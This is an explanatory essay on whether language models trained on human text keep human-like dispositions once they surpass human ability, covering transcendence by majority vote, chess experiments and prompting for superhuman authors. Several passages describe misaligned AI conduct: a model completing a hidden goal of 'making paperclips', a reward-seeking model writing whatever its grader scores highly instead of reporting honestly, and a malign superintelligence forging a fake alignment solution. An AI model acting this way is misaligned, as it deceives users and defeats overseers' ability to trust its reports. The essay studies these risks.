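# Whether AI systems trained on human text keep human-like dispositions once they exceed human ability

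## What it means for a model's dispositions to come from people

A large language model is a neural network that learns to produce text by predicting an enormous body of mostly human writing. Developers then train it further to work as a chat assistant, or as an agent that carries out tasks on its own. The model's first habits, concepts and apparent values come from the human writing. That writing includes stories and guesses about agents more capable than any person, but no real record of how one behaves, because until very recently none existed. The best models now do some work that no person has managed to do, and researchers disagree about what happens at that point to the tendencies the models picked up from people.

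### Where human influence enters, and where it can fade

Training begins with pretraining. The model receives the opening of a document (a news article, a forum thread, some code) and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next piece more likely, and this repeats across a vast number of documents. Training reduces the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next piece. The value of −log p is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The model can lower the average only by matching what people wrote, whether or not it was true or kind.

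To match what people wrote, a model needs a good deal of understanding. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can't continue reliably without some grasp of long multiplication. People are harder to predict than arithmetic, but predicting them also takes understanding. The paper, written by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a short story completed by an early-stage Claude. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model has to keep track of what Linda believes and what David wants. Researchers call the characters that a model can simulate in this way, real or fictional, personas.

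A model that has finished pretraining but had no further training is called a base model. It has no settled character and will continue a sermon or a ransom note equally readily. It can still serve as a crude assistant if the prompt makes a helpful reply the most likely continuation. In 2021, Askell and colleagues did this by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

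Post-training covers everything after that. Developers run the model through dialogues between a user and an assistant, making the replies they like more likely and the others less likely. People influence the model a second time here, by writing some of the example replies and judging which ones are good. But a growing part of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces an output, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scorer can be a person, or it can be a program that runs the model's code or checks its final answer. With a program as the scorer, the process doesn't depend on whether a human would ever have produced that output.

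Human influence can fade during reinforcement learning (RL), and board games show how far. In 2017, Silver and colleagues started from networks with random settings and used RL to train them to superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go, without any human games to learn from. Whatever pursues victory inside such a network didn't come from people. A language model differs because its RL starts from a base model trained on human text. Still, Marks and colleagues expect that massively scaling up post-training will make models less similar to their base models.

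Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a companion piece, adds that post-training already grew substantially during 2025. Marks and colleagues did not find that human-like characters became a worse guide to how assistants behave over that year, though they describe this as an intuitive judgement, which carries less weight than a measurement.

### Human-anchored dispositions

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as telling the truth or seeking control. A human-anchored disposition is one that a model has because it learned to predict or imitate people. For example, when Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". A developer would have little reason to train a model to speak as if it had human ancestors. More likely, the model picked up this wording from its training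 text, because nearly everyone who has explained sugar cravings was human and wrote "our".

Other cases are odder. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. The Gemini case is stronger evidence that such habits come from people, because a habit that hurts performance is hard to attribute to training that rewards performance.

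The definition says "because" since a model can resemble people for other reasons. Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly, for example, so a warm reply from Claude is weak evidence of an inherited disposition. A human-anchored disposition also need not be good, or even one that humans have. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about not revealing a secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Hardly anyone has that goal. It comes from a well-known thought experiment about AI takeover, which people have retold many times in the text that models train on.

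Comparing a finished model with its base model is a rough way to tell where a disposition came from. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads means a probability puzzle about dice, and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favoured the preferred task across fifty variants of the setup, whereas the base model typically gave the two results about even odds. Preferring a dice puzzle to mass poisoning is very human, but the tendency to skew the coin flip towards that preference came from post-training. Many dispositions probably have a similar mix of sources, which makes it harder to say how much of a model's good behaviour depends on what it learned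 from human text.

### Superhuman at one task, ordinary at another

Superhuman here means better than the best humans at a stated task. The Go networks of 2017 were superhuman at Go but could not write text, so whether a model is superhuman depends on the task.

AI systems now exceed human ability at some tasks, or come close. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. A solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, came out the same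 day and was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. Models are also improving at software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for the evaluation nonprofit METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds about half the time.

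Alpöge and Claude produced the Riemann proof together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting to a harder one, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nobody can yet read the proof in the ordinary way. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, notes that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages before he dismissed it as an "unreadable travesty of slop". People can still be sure the theorem is true because a machine can check the proof, but they have no comparable machine for checking a model's dispositions.

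Measurements suggest that AI ability is very uneven, although some people wondered whether the proof marked the beginning of superintelligence, as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported. METR calculates a time horizon by timing human experts on each task, fitting a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading too much into this number. In May 2026 METR added a notice that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. The tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who already knows the project. Results also vary a lot among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours,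 an agent built on the older GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum writer, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a measured horizon of ten hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The growth rate barely changed in any version of the analysis.

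Models do worse on real work than on benchmarks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. A success rate just under half implies a 50% horizon of very roughly two to four hours on that kind of research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures of this kind with benchmarks at 80% reliability. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail.

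Models' judgement is weaker still. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, METR's staff considered none of them useful, although the newest models are now "borderline above the bar" where a year ago they were clearly below it. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, similarly reports that the company's systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

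Models have advanced furthest in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer and RL is easiest to apply. So models tend to surpass people on the tasks where training can depend least on human examples. This is some reason to doubt that human-like character will automatically persist as ability grows. It isn't decisive, because a model could learn inhuman ways of proving theorems and still treat the person who asked for the proof much as a human would.

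### Three questions that often get run together

Whether a model can produce superhuman work is a question about its ability, while whether its dispositions stay the same when it does is a question about its character. A third question, whether human values have definite implications for the new situations, is about the values themselves and would arise even if the model's character never changed. People often answer one of these questions and claim to have settled another. The Riemann proof, for instance, establishes ability on one task but provides almost no evidence about the rest.

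Doing superhuman work is different from being in an off-distribution situation, meaning one unlike anything in the model's training data. A mathematician asking a colleague for an idea is a familiar scene, even if the idea is better than any human's. Even a mediocre model can end up in a situation with almost no human precedent. Marks and colleagues mention an AI that directly operates physical infrastructure in hundreds of scattered factories, and an AI that has to coordinate with many copies of itself. If one of those copies makes a promise, a model could have fully inherited the human sense of promise-keeping and still be unable to tell from it whether the promise binds the other copies, because people formed that sense in a world where nobody had copies.

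### Two views and three outcomes

On one view, a network that learns to predict what people write becomes human-like because it acquires their concepts and characters, and later training mostly picks out one of those characters and adjusts it. This is roughly what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model. Anthropic writes that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that is not human-like.

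Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold the opposing view, that training produces alien minds. They argue that a model can learn to predict people without being like them, and that training instils whatever inner drives happen to produce high scores. They expect these drives to diverge from what humans want once an AI is powerful enough to act on its drives.

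Both views are compatible with an assistant that is polite and says "our ancestors" today, so this behavior does little to decide between them. They differ over what happens as ability grows. Any given disposition could persist, be replaced by others, or remain but no longer lead to definite answers. Different dispositions in the same model might have different outcomes.

A future model might, for example, have to report to its users on a proof as long as Alpöge's. If its honesty has persisted, it will point out any step it could not justify, as a careful mathematician would. If reward-seeking (choosing actions because they will be scored highly, whatever users or developers want) has replaced honesty, the model will write whatever the grader will score highly, and its report may look exactly like the honest one wherever the grader can check the claims. In the remaining case, the model still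 aims to write an honest summary, but any summary short enough for a person to read leaves out nearly all of a 250,000-page argument, and people have never had to work out which omissions on that scale would be misleading.

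## How a model trained on people can outperform them

A model that only imitates people can still outperform all of them, because people make different mistakes and the model can leave out many of those mistakes. This is the simplest way to exceed human ability, and the easiest case in which to follow what happens to human-like dispositions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out the basic case in *Transcendence*, their term for a model outperforming everyone who produced its training data.

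### From an average to a vote

Suppose a model learns to predict perfectly the recorded games of a thousand chess players of modest ability. It learns the average of the players' habits, so if 40% of them would push a certain pawn in some position, the model gives that move a probability of 40%. If f₁ to fₖ are the move probabilities of k players, the model learns f̄ = (f₁ + … + fₖ)/k.

If the model then picks moves at random according to those probabilities, it can't beat the best player. Each move is in effect the choice of one player drawn at random, so the model's expected score R is the average of the players' scores, and an average never exceeds its largest member:

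R(f̄) = (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ))/k ≤ max R(fᵢ)

A model trained on three players who would earn 50, 60 and 70 points earns 60. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a model with unlimited data, so better imitation wouldn't help. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to supply the data for every position.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how the model samples its moves, helps. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower temperatures favour whatever was already likely. Suppose the average puts 40% on the best move and 20% on each of three others. At a temperature of 0.5 the best move's share rises to 57%, at 0.1 it is 99.7%, and near zero the model plays the best move every time. Nobody in the data has to play that well. This effect is usually called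 "majority vote", which is slightly inaccurate because the best move only needs more support than any other single move, and here it wins with 40%.

Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, illustrate this with a chess game in an auditorium. Ben has never played chess, but whenever it's his turn, an audience of weak players shouts out moves. Each player blunders now and then, but they rarely all blunder at the same moment, so Ben plays better than anyone in the room by following the loudest shout.

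The players have to make different mistakes. For example, two players might each find the right move 40% of the time and otherwise always play a favourite blunder, which is different for each player. At near-zero temperature, a model trained on either player alone would always blunder, because it gives the blunder a 60% probability. A model trained on both gives the right move 40% and each blunder 30%, so it always plays the right move.

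### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million parameters, small for language models, on human games from the chess site Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The networks received the games as plain text, with no board and no rules. The text also left out players' ratings, so nobody could ask the networks to imitate a stronger player. Each network played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish and forfeited any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

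At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 networks both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere puts the 1000 network nearer 1450. Both networks played better than the people whose games they were trained on, but a rating of 1500 is still only roughly average. The 1500 network did not exceed the level of its training data.

Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In the 1000 network's games, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose only from about 23% to 30%. This fits the idea that the network mostly learned to avoid occasional serious mistakes.

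The paper's explanation for the 1500 network's failure is that its data was less diverse. In common positions, the players rated up to 1000 spread their choices over the most moves and the players rated up to 1500 over the fewest. A 1000-rated player may be much like a 1500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, but the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. This explanation is a hypothesis resting on three datasets, and the diversity measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where almost every position is unique. Maia 1, an earlier model of players rated 1100 to 1200, also plays at about 1500, according to Zhang and Malach. Four models with different data therefore ended up near the same rating, which may be the level of play left once the scattered mistakes are gone.

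Language models benefit from low temperature too. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compared several ways of sampling from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open base model, on 500 competition maths problems. Ordinary sampling solved 49.6% of them and low temperature solved 69.0%. Power sampling, a slower method that sharpens the probabilities of whole answers rather than of one word at a time, solved 74.8%, and a version of the model trained with RL solved 78.5%. This doesn't strictly demonstrate transcendence, because nobody knows how the people who wrote the training text would have scored, but it does suggest that much of the ability was already in the base model. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) later found that power sampling helps mainly by picking out answers to which the base model already gives a high probability.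 When the researchers sampled more accurately from the sharpened distribution, the gains beyond low temperature were noisy and depended on the model.

### Combining people who know different things

The players in the chess data all played the same game, but lawyers and marine biologists mostly write about different things. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to experts in different subjects in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They call the voting effect skill denoising and add two more routes, skill selection and skill generalisation. To test all three, they simulated experts who wrote sentences about a made-up world, so that a model couldn't know the answers from pretraining.

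In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature, but stayed near the experts' level at a temperature of 1. A true answer with only 20% support can easily be the most common answer when the errors are spread over many alternatives.

Skill selation works even when the non-experts share a misconception, provided that whoever knows more about a question also tends to write more about it. For two experts a and b, this means that the average of (rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b) over the test questions must be positive, where r is how well each expert does on a question and g is the chance that a text on that question comes from that expert. The models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts who stuck closely to their own subjects, even though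 each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

The condition sometimes fails. Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that the people who talk most about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience may be the least accurate about them. When asked about the characteristics of Virgos, GPT-4 listed traits matter-of-factly, as an astrologer would.

Skill generalisation covers questions that no single expert can answer. One expert might know who composed an anthem and another where that composer was born, and the model has to say where the anthem's composer was born. Abreu and colleagues got 34% accuracy on such questions, against 20% for a simple guessing rule. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step. This is the weakest of the three results, but it matters most for how far imitation can go. Cunningham distinguishes between beating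 the best person overall and beating whoever is best at each question. A model can do the first by averaging out errors and pooling specialists, but to do the second it has to infer answers from the data that none of the people who wrote it could have given.

### The same arithmetic applied to dispositions

None of these experiments measured character, but the arithmetic is the same whether the options are chess moves or ways of treating people. Suppose a contractor notices that she has overcharged a client, who hasn't spotted it, and 70% of the people who write such scenes would have her own up. With ordinary sampling, a model trained on those scenes owns up 70% of the time. At a temperature near zero it always does, which makes it more reliably honest than the writers were as a group. But if 60% of the writers would have her keep quiet, the same procedure produces a model that always keeps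 quiet, even though the other 40% would have her own up.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for questions with two possible answers. If each vote is right with probability ½ + γ, the chance that a majority of m votes is wrong is at most e^(−2mγ²). If each vote is right with probability ½ − γ, the chance that the majority is right has the same upper limit. With 501 votes and γ = 0.1, that limit is below 1 in 20,000. Majority voting therefore turns a 60% lean towards either honesty or deceit into a near-certainty, and adding votes brings it closer to certainty.

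In real text, a low temperature may not select the most common decision, because temperature acts on one word at a time. Suppose 60% of replies are honest but split evenly among three opening words, while the dishonest 40% all open with the same word. At near-zero temperature, the model picks the dishonest opening, which has a 40% probability against 20% for each honest one, and continues from there. A model could therefore act in a way that most authors would have rejected, only because honest people phrase things in more ways.

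Developers can also train a model on its own majority vote. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one, without any outside check. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, report that this added an average of 20.4 percentage points across seven models and five benchmarks. But training rewards a popular answer even when it's false, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such an answer's share of the vote then grows from round to round. Training a disposition this way would presumably turn a slight lean in either direction into a fixed habit.

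If the analogy holds, a model improved by this route would behave like a steadier human rather than a new kind of mind. It would do what is typical in each kind of scene, without the lapses of a tired or tempted person, but also without the rare act of courage that only a few authors would have written. Generating text word by word can produce odd mixtures, but the parts are still human. Zhang and colleagues are similarly modest about ability, writing that denoising is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

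### Shared errors and missing skills

Voting can't remove an error that most people share. The forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* argues that a language model's ceiling is the wisdom of the crowd rather than of its individual members, and cites Francis Galton's 1906 study of a weight-guessing competition. The median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds for an ox that weighed 1,198. One commenter objected that human error might be mostly bias, which doesn't average out, rather than noise. The objection seems particularly strong for dispositions. Unlike people guessing the weight of an ox, people judging their own conduct have a reason to err in the same direction. If they all judge themselves too leniently, the majority verdict would also be too lenient.

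Current reasoning models have the same problem with maths. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition questions to three open models and took a majority vote over 16 responses from each model. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no way of counting the responses could have produced it. Sixteen responses from one model probably share more errors than sixteen people's answers would, which makes this a harder test of voting than Galton's crowd.

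The other limit is that the model may lack a skill, either because it isn't in the data or because the model hasn't learned it from the data. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied power sampling to a small base model, Qwen3-4B. On the same kind of competition problems that Karan and Du used, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, but the number of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 408 to 400. Power sampling had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On harder problems from AIME, an American competition for school students, power sampling gave no consistent gain, whereas RL raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

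People can solve AIME problems, so that gap reflects what one small model had learned rather than what the people who wrote its training text knew. No one had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so a vote could not have picked one out. Combining known ideas from different fields, as in skill generalisation, could account for some of the progress from earlier work to a proof. Abreu and colleagues call the rest skill discovery and leave it outside their framework.

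## What a model does when asked to write as a mind smarter than any author

Averaging removes people's scattered mistakes, but it can't supply an idea that nobody in the data had. A more direct way to seek one is to begin a document with a line crediting it to the greatest mathematician who ever lived, or to an AI far smarter than any human, and let the model continue. A base model has learned to continue documents, not to obey such lines, so what it writes depends on who would likely have written a document that begins this way.

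### The prompt as evidence about its author

Text rarely comes labeled with its author's ability, but ability affects what comes next, so a good predictor has to estimate it. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found such an estimate inside a small network trained only to predict the next character in records of human chess games. He applied a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the network's internal numbers. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

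The estimate affects how well the network plays. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, it scored 69.6% from the normal starting position but only 16.7% when each game began with twenty random moves. Some of that drop could come from bad positions, but the probe also classified 99.4% of the randomly started games as low-skill. Karvonen then calculated the average difference between the network's internal numbers in high-skill and low-skill games. Adding this "skill vector" while the network played raised its score in the randomly started games to 43.2%. So the network had been playing worse than it could, apparently because people who make senseless opening moves usually keep playing badly.

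More generally, a model's prediction is a sum over possible sources:

P(text | prompt) = Σ P(source | prompt) × P(text | source, prompt)

By Bayes' rule, each source's weight in this sum is proportional to how common the source is, multiplied by how likely it would be to produce the prompt. A well-trained network should behave roughly as if it computed this sum, even if it doesn't do so explicitly.

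Suppose a prompt introduces a cure for Alzheimer's disease by "an intellect far beyond any human". The model has to infer what kind of author would write the text that follows. It could be a human expert with an exaggerated introduction, a novelist who only needs the cure to sound clever, an existing chatbot playing a part, or someone imagining what a superintelligence would write and what motives it would have. The user wants a different author, one who exceeds the best experts as they exceed novices. The model has learned from plenty of text by the other kinds of author but none by this one, so it initially gives this one a low probability. Even if it settled on this author, it would still have to work out what the author would write.

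Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give a small example of the weights shifting in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there is no single solution, as most articles with that title would. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, naming an alignment research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution and outlined it in generalities. The new heading produced a bolder claim, but it's hard to see any more of a solution in the text. They show only one attempt with each heading, on a model that had already had some post-training, so the example illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

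### When the likeliest author is an AI

The better the output a user asks for, the less likely it is that a human wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a predictor that sees an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, the best explanation would have been that exceptional people had played it, but by 2022 the predictor would infer that an engine almost certainly had.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided this gets. Suppose engines play 1% of all recorded games, and a game this strong has a probability of 0.1 if an engine is playing and one in a million if people are. The odds in favour of an engine are then

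(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 1,010

or about 1,000 to 1, even though an ordinary game would still be 99 to 1 in favour of people. For 1990, replace the 0.1 with one in a billion, since engines hardly ever played that well, and the odds favour a human by about 100,000 to 1.

An AI author isn't necessarily dangerous. A chess engine, for example, only plays chess. Hubinger and colleagues worry about requests for things like a complete solution to AI alignment, where a malign superintelligence would have a reason to write a convincing fake. The training data doesn't have to include such an author, because the model only needs to understand the idea well enough to give it some small probability. That probability is larger when humans would be unlikely to fulfil the request. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent itself, either. Nobody should take advice from a human researcher who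 is trying to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, and the same is true of a model with human-level ability.

They also argue that there is a limit to how unlikely a request can safely be. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a malign superintelligence already exists in secret and can forge any document. If humans had a 1 in 100 chance of producing the requested document, they are still 100 times likelier than the superintelligence to have written it. If their chance was one in a million, the superintelligence is 100 times likelier.

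This calculation assumes that the forger would certainly produce that particular document. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a lower chance would change the limit. If only one in a thousand such AIs would produce it, a human author is again more likely, by 10 to 1. An astonishing document could also be a joke, a short story or the work of a crank, all of which are far more common than secret superintelligences. That seems to be the main reason to doubt that a simple request for genius would make a model imitate a malign AI. This reason is weaker when the prompt contains evidence that a crank couldn't fake. To rule out fiction, Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding reliable news coverage and signed endorsements from researchers, but a superintelligence could supposedly fake those too, so they wouldn't rule out a forger.

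They consider several ways to keep the inferred author human. A prompt could describe a world where AI progress has stopped, perhaps because a disaster destroyed the chip factories or because of a nuclear war that some safety researchers survived. This makes it less likely that a future AI wrote the text, but no less likely that an existing one did. Users could also split a hard problem into pieces that people might plausibly solve, and request each piece separately. But users couldn't then build on the answers by including them in later prompts, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight is even less likely to be human work than the same research appearing after a year.

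The remaining option is to ask for less, with users making increasingly improbable requests and stopping when the answers no longer improve, since going further adds risk without adding ability. Hubinger and colleagues think careful prompting might reach the level of the best conceivable group of humans, but that asking for anything beyond any human society "essentially guarantees" that the model will predict an AI author. If they are right, the dispositions in the output can remain human up to roughly that level, and beyond it they depend on what the model predicts about AIs. This applies to models that work as predictors, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether that still describes a model after reinforcement learning.

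### How far a model could extrapolate

Even if the model settles on the author the user wanted, Dearnaley (2023) argues in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("foom" is slang for explosive self-improvement) that it would portray that author poorly. He imagines a network with enough computing capacity to simulate someone with an IQ of 1000. He doubts that such a score means much, so he defines it by the computation the simulation would need. A base model of that size would still produce "an exquisitely accurate portrayal of a very average human", because its training data contains nobody with an IQ of 1000 and very little text by anybody above 160. It could gain some superhuman skills, such as writing in one pass the kind of article that took a group of people months to edit.

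Dearnaley guesses that prompting and fine-tuning might stretch this to an IQ of 180, perhaps 200 or 220, and grants 240 for the sake of argument. These are guesses without measurements behind them, but he does explain why extrapolation should get harder, by separating the effects of higher intelligence into orders:

- Zeroth-order effects are more of the same: the smarter mind solves familiar problems faster and with fewer mistakes.
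- First-order effects include a larger vocabulary, more skills, and reliable success at problems that the other mind solves only occasionally.
- Second-order effects are new abilities, where the smarter mind sometimes solves problems that the other had essentially no chance of solving.
- Third-order effects come from those new abilities combining with each other and with the old ones.
- Higher orders come from growing up in a whole society of equally smart people, with their teachers, books and earlier discoveries.

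Someone portraying a genius can easily manage the first two. Film geniuses talk fast and know everything, but make mistakes that a real genius would not. Dearnaley thinks the higher orders matter more than speed and vocabulary, and there are no examples of them to copy.

He thinks the way forward is to build the missing examples in stages. Simulated people with an IQ of 240 would write at least another internet's worth of text, developers would train a new model on it, and that model would extrapolate a bit further. He assumes that simulating an IQ of 240 takes 2.4 times the computation of simulating an IQ of 100. By the usual scaling rules, a model 2.4 times larger also needs 2.4 times as much text. Producing the new corpus would therefore take 2.4², or about 6, times as much computation as simulating the writing of today's internet. If each corpus lets the next model reach an IQ 1.5 times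 as high, as in the step from 160 to 240, getting past 1000 would take corpora at 240, 360, 540 and 810. These would require about 6, 13, 29 and 66 times the computation needed to simulate today's internet. Many of the simulated scientists would also have to run real experiments, which adding computers can't speed up.

In a postscript, Dearnaley made an exception for fields where a computer can check answers quickly, such as mathematics and perhaps coding, because a model can generate its own verified training data there and go far beyond people. He suggested that vastly superhuman AI mathematicians might arrive long before comparable scientists. So far, events in 2026 fit the exception quite well. A computer can check Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while models' judgement about research has lagged behind. But this is only weak evidence for his main argument, because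 a mathematician steered the search for the proof, and the result doesn't show how well a model would do by simply portraying a smarter author. The gap might also be shorter than he suggested, since models' judgement has improved noticeably within a year.

Text depends on more than its author's ability, which weakens any claim that human ability limits what a model can learn from prediction. For example, a web page might give a very large number and then its two prime factors. The author only had to multiply the factors, but a model predicting the page from left to right has to find them, which is much harder. Scientific data is similar, because the results of an experiment depend on nature and not on how clever the experimenter was. A model could therefore learn things that no author knew, though it could still leave them out when it writes as a person who didn't know them.

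A model writing as an author smarter than any human would also need to give that author a character. In *Motivating Alignment of LLM-Powered Agents*, Dearnaley (2024) expects human psychology to apply to the agents that language models simulate, and he doesn't find this very comforting. People cooperate well with others of roughly equal power, but those who gained absolute power have a terrible record. He considers having a model portray someone old, wise and selfless who loves every human being as a grandparent would. But people can love only so many others, and he admits that caring about 100,000 people exactly 100,000 times as much as about one is outside human emotional psychology. To simulate a powerful and reliably kind agent, the model would therefore have to extrapolate the kindness as well as the intelligence.

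### Chess models told to play at a higher level

Chess is convenient for testing such requests because ratings measure skill. *ChessGPT* (2023) reports that the quality of its base model's moves hardly changed with the rating in the prompt, perhaps because the model had learned an average way of playing for all ratings.

In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) built a chess network that takes instructions in plain English and follows many of them well. Told to castle queenside and attack with its pawns, one version castled queenside in 89% of games, up from 13%. But neither requests for strong play nor "play badly on purpose" changed its strength. Badanin attributes this to the training data, where the descriptions all went with games by strong players, so the network never had a chance to learn what weak play meant. Naming specific bad habits did work, and "move instantly without thinking and ignore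 every threat" lowered its rating from 1794 to 1605. A request apparently has an effect only if the training data contains the contrast it refers to. Ordinary text often contrasts novices with experts, but it has very little on the difference between an expert and something far better.

Other networks receive the players' ratings as a separate input. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million human games. It represents a rating of k as a blend of two learned inputs, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000:

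e = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k)/2500

A user could enter a rating of 3500, which makes γ equal to −0.2 and the blend 1.2 × e_strong − 0.2 × e_weak. The formula still works, but no training game had that input, so the data doesn't determine how the network should respond. Even within the human range, a high rating wasn't enough for Allie to match opponents rated 2500. It also had to search, trying out possible continuations before choosing a move. The search relied on Allie's own predictions of moves and results, which it had learned entirely from people, so the extra strength came from more computation.

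Newer networks of this type have the same difficulty. In his matches, Badanin set human-imitating models to a rating of 2800 if they accepted a rating as input. Maia-3, the strongest that played without search, performed at 2271. Part of that gap may come from a difference in rating scales, because he measured strength against a limited version of Stockfish, whose ratings don't correspond exactly to human ratings.

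Karvonen also tried to improve his network's play from the normal starting position by adding the skill vector that had helped so much after random openings. The score rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the vector cut it to 11.9%, and adding or subtracting too much produced illegal moves and random characters. The test isn't entirely fair, since the average player in the data was already better than the network and there may have been little extra skill to bring out. Still, the result suggests that moving a network further along the direction that separates good players from bad ones needn't produce superhuman play.

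A model can imitate a weaker mind much more easily than a smarter one. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of chess players at a given rating, including their mistakes. They picked positions where it blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating, so Maia-2 still represents a threat even when it imitates a novice who would overlook it. When they retrained only the final layer, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A model's human-level performance in a human role is therefore poor evidence of what it knows. However, the retraining did not uncover any skill beyond Maia-2's normal range, because it already solved these positions at its highest rating.

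### Agents asked for a higher score

Some AI agents learn from records of earlier play and let users request a result directly. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced a well-known example. Each training record lists the situation, the action, and the "return-to-go", which is the total reward from that moment to the end. The user enters the total they want, and the network predicts the actions that would go with it. After every step, the program subtracts the reward just earned from the requested total.

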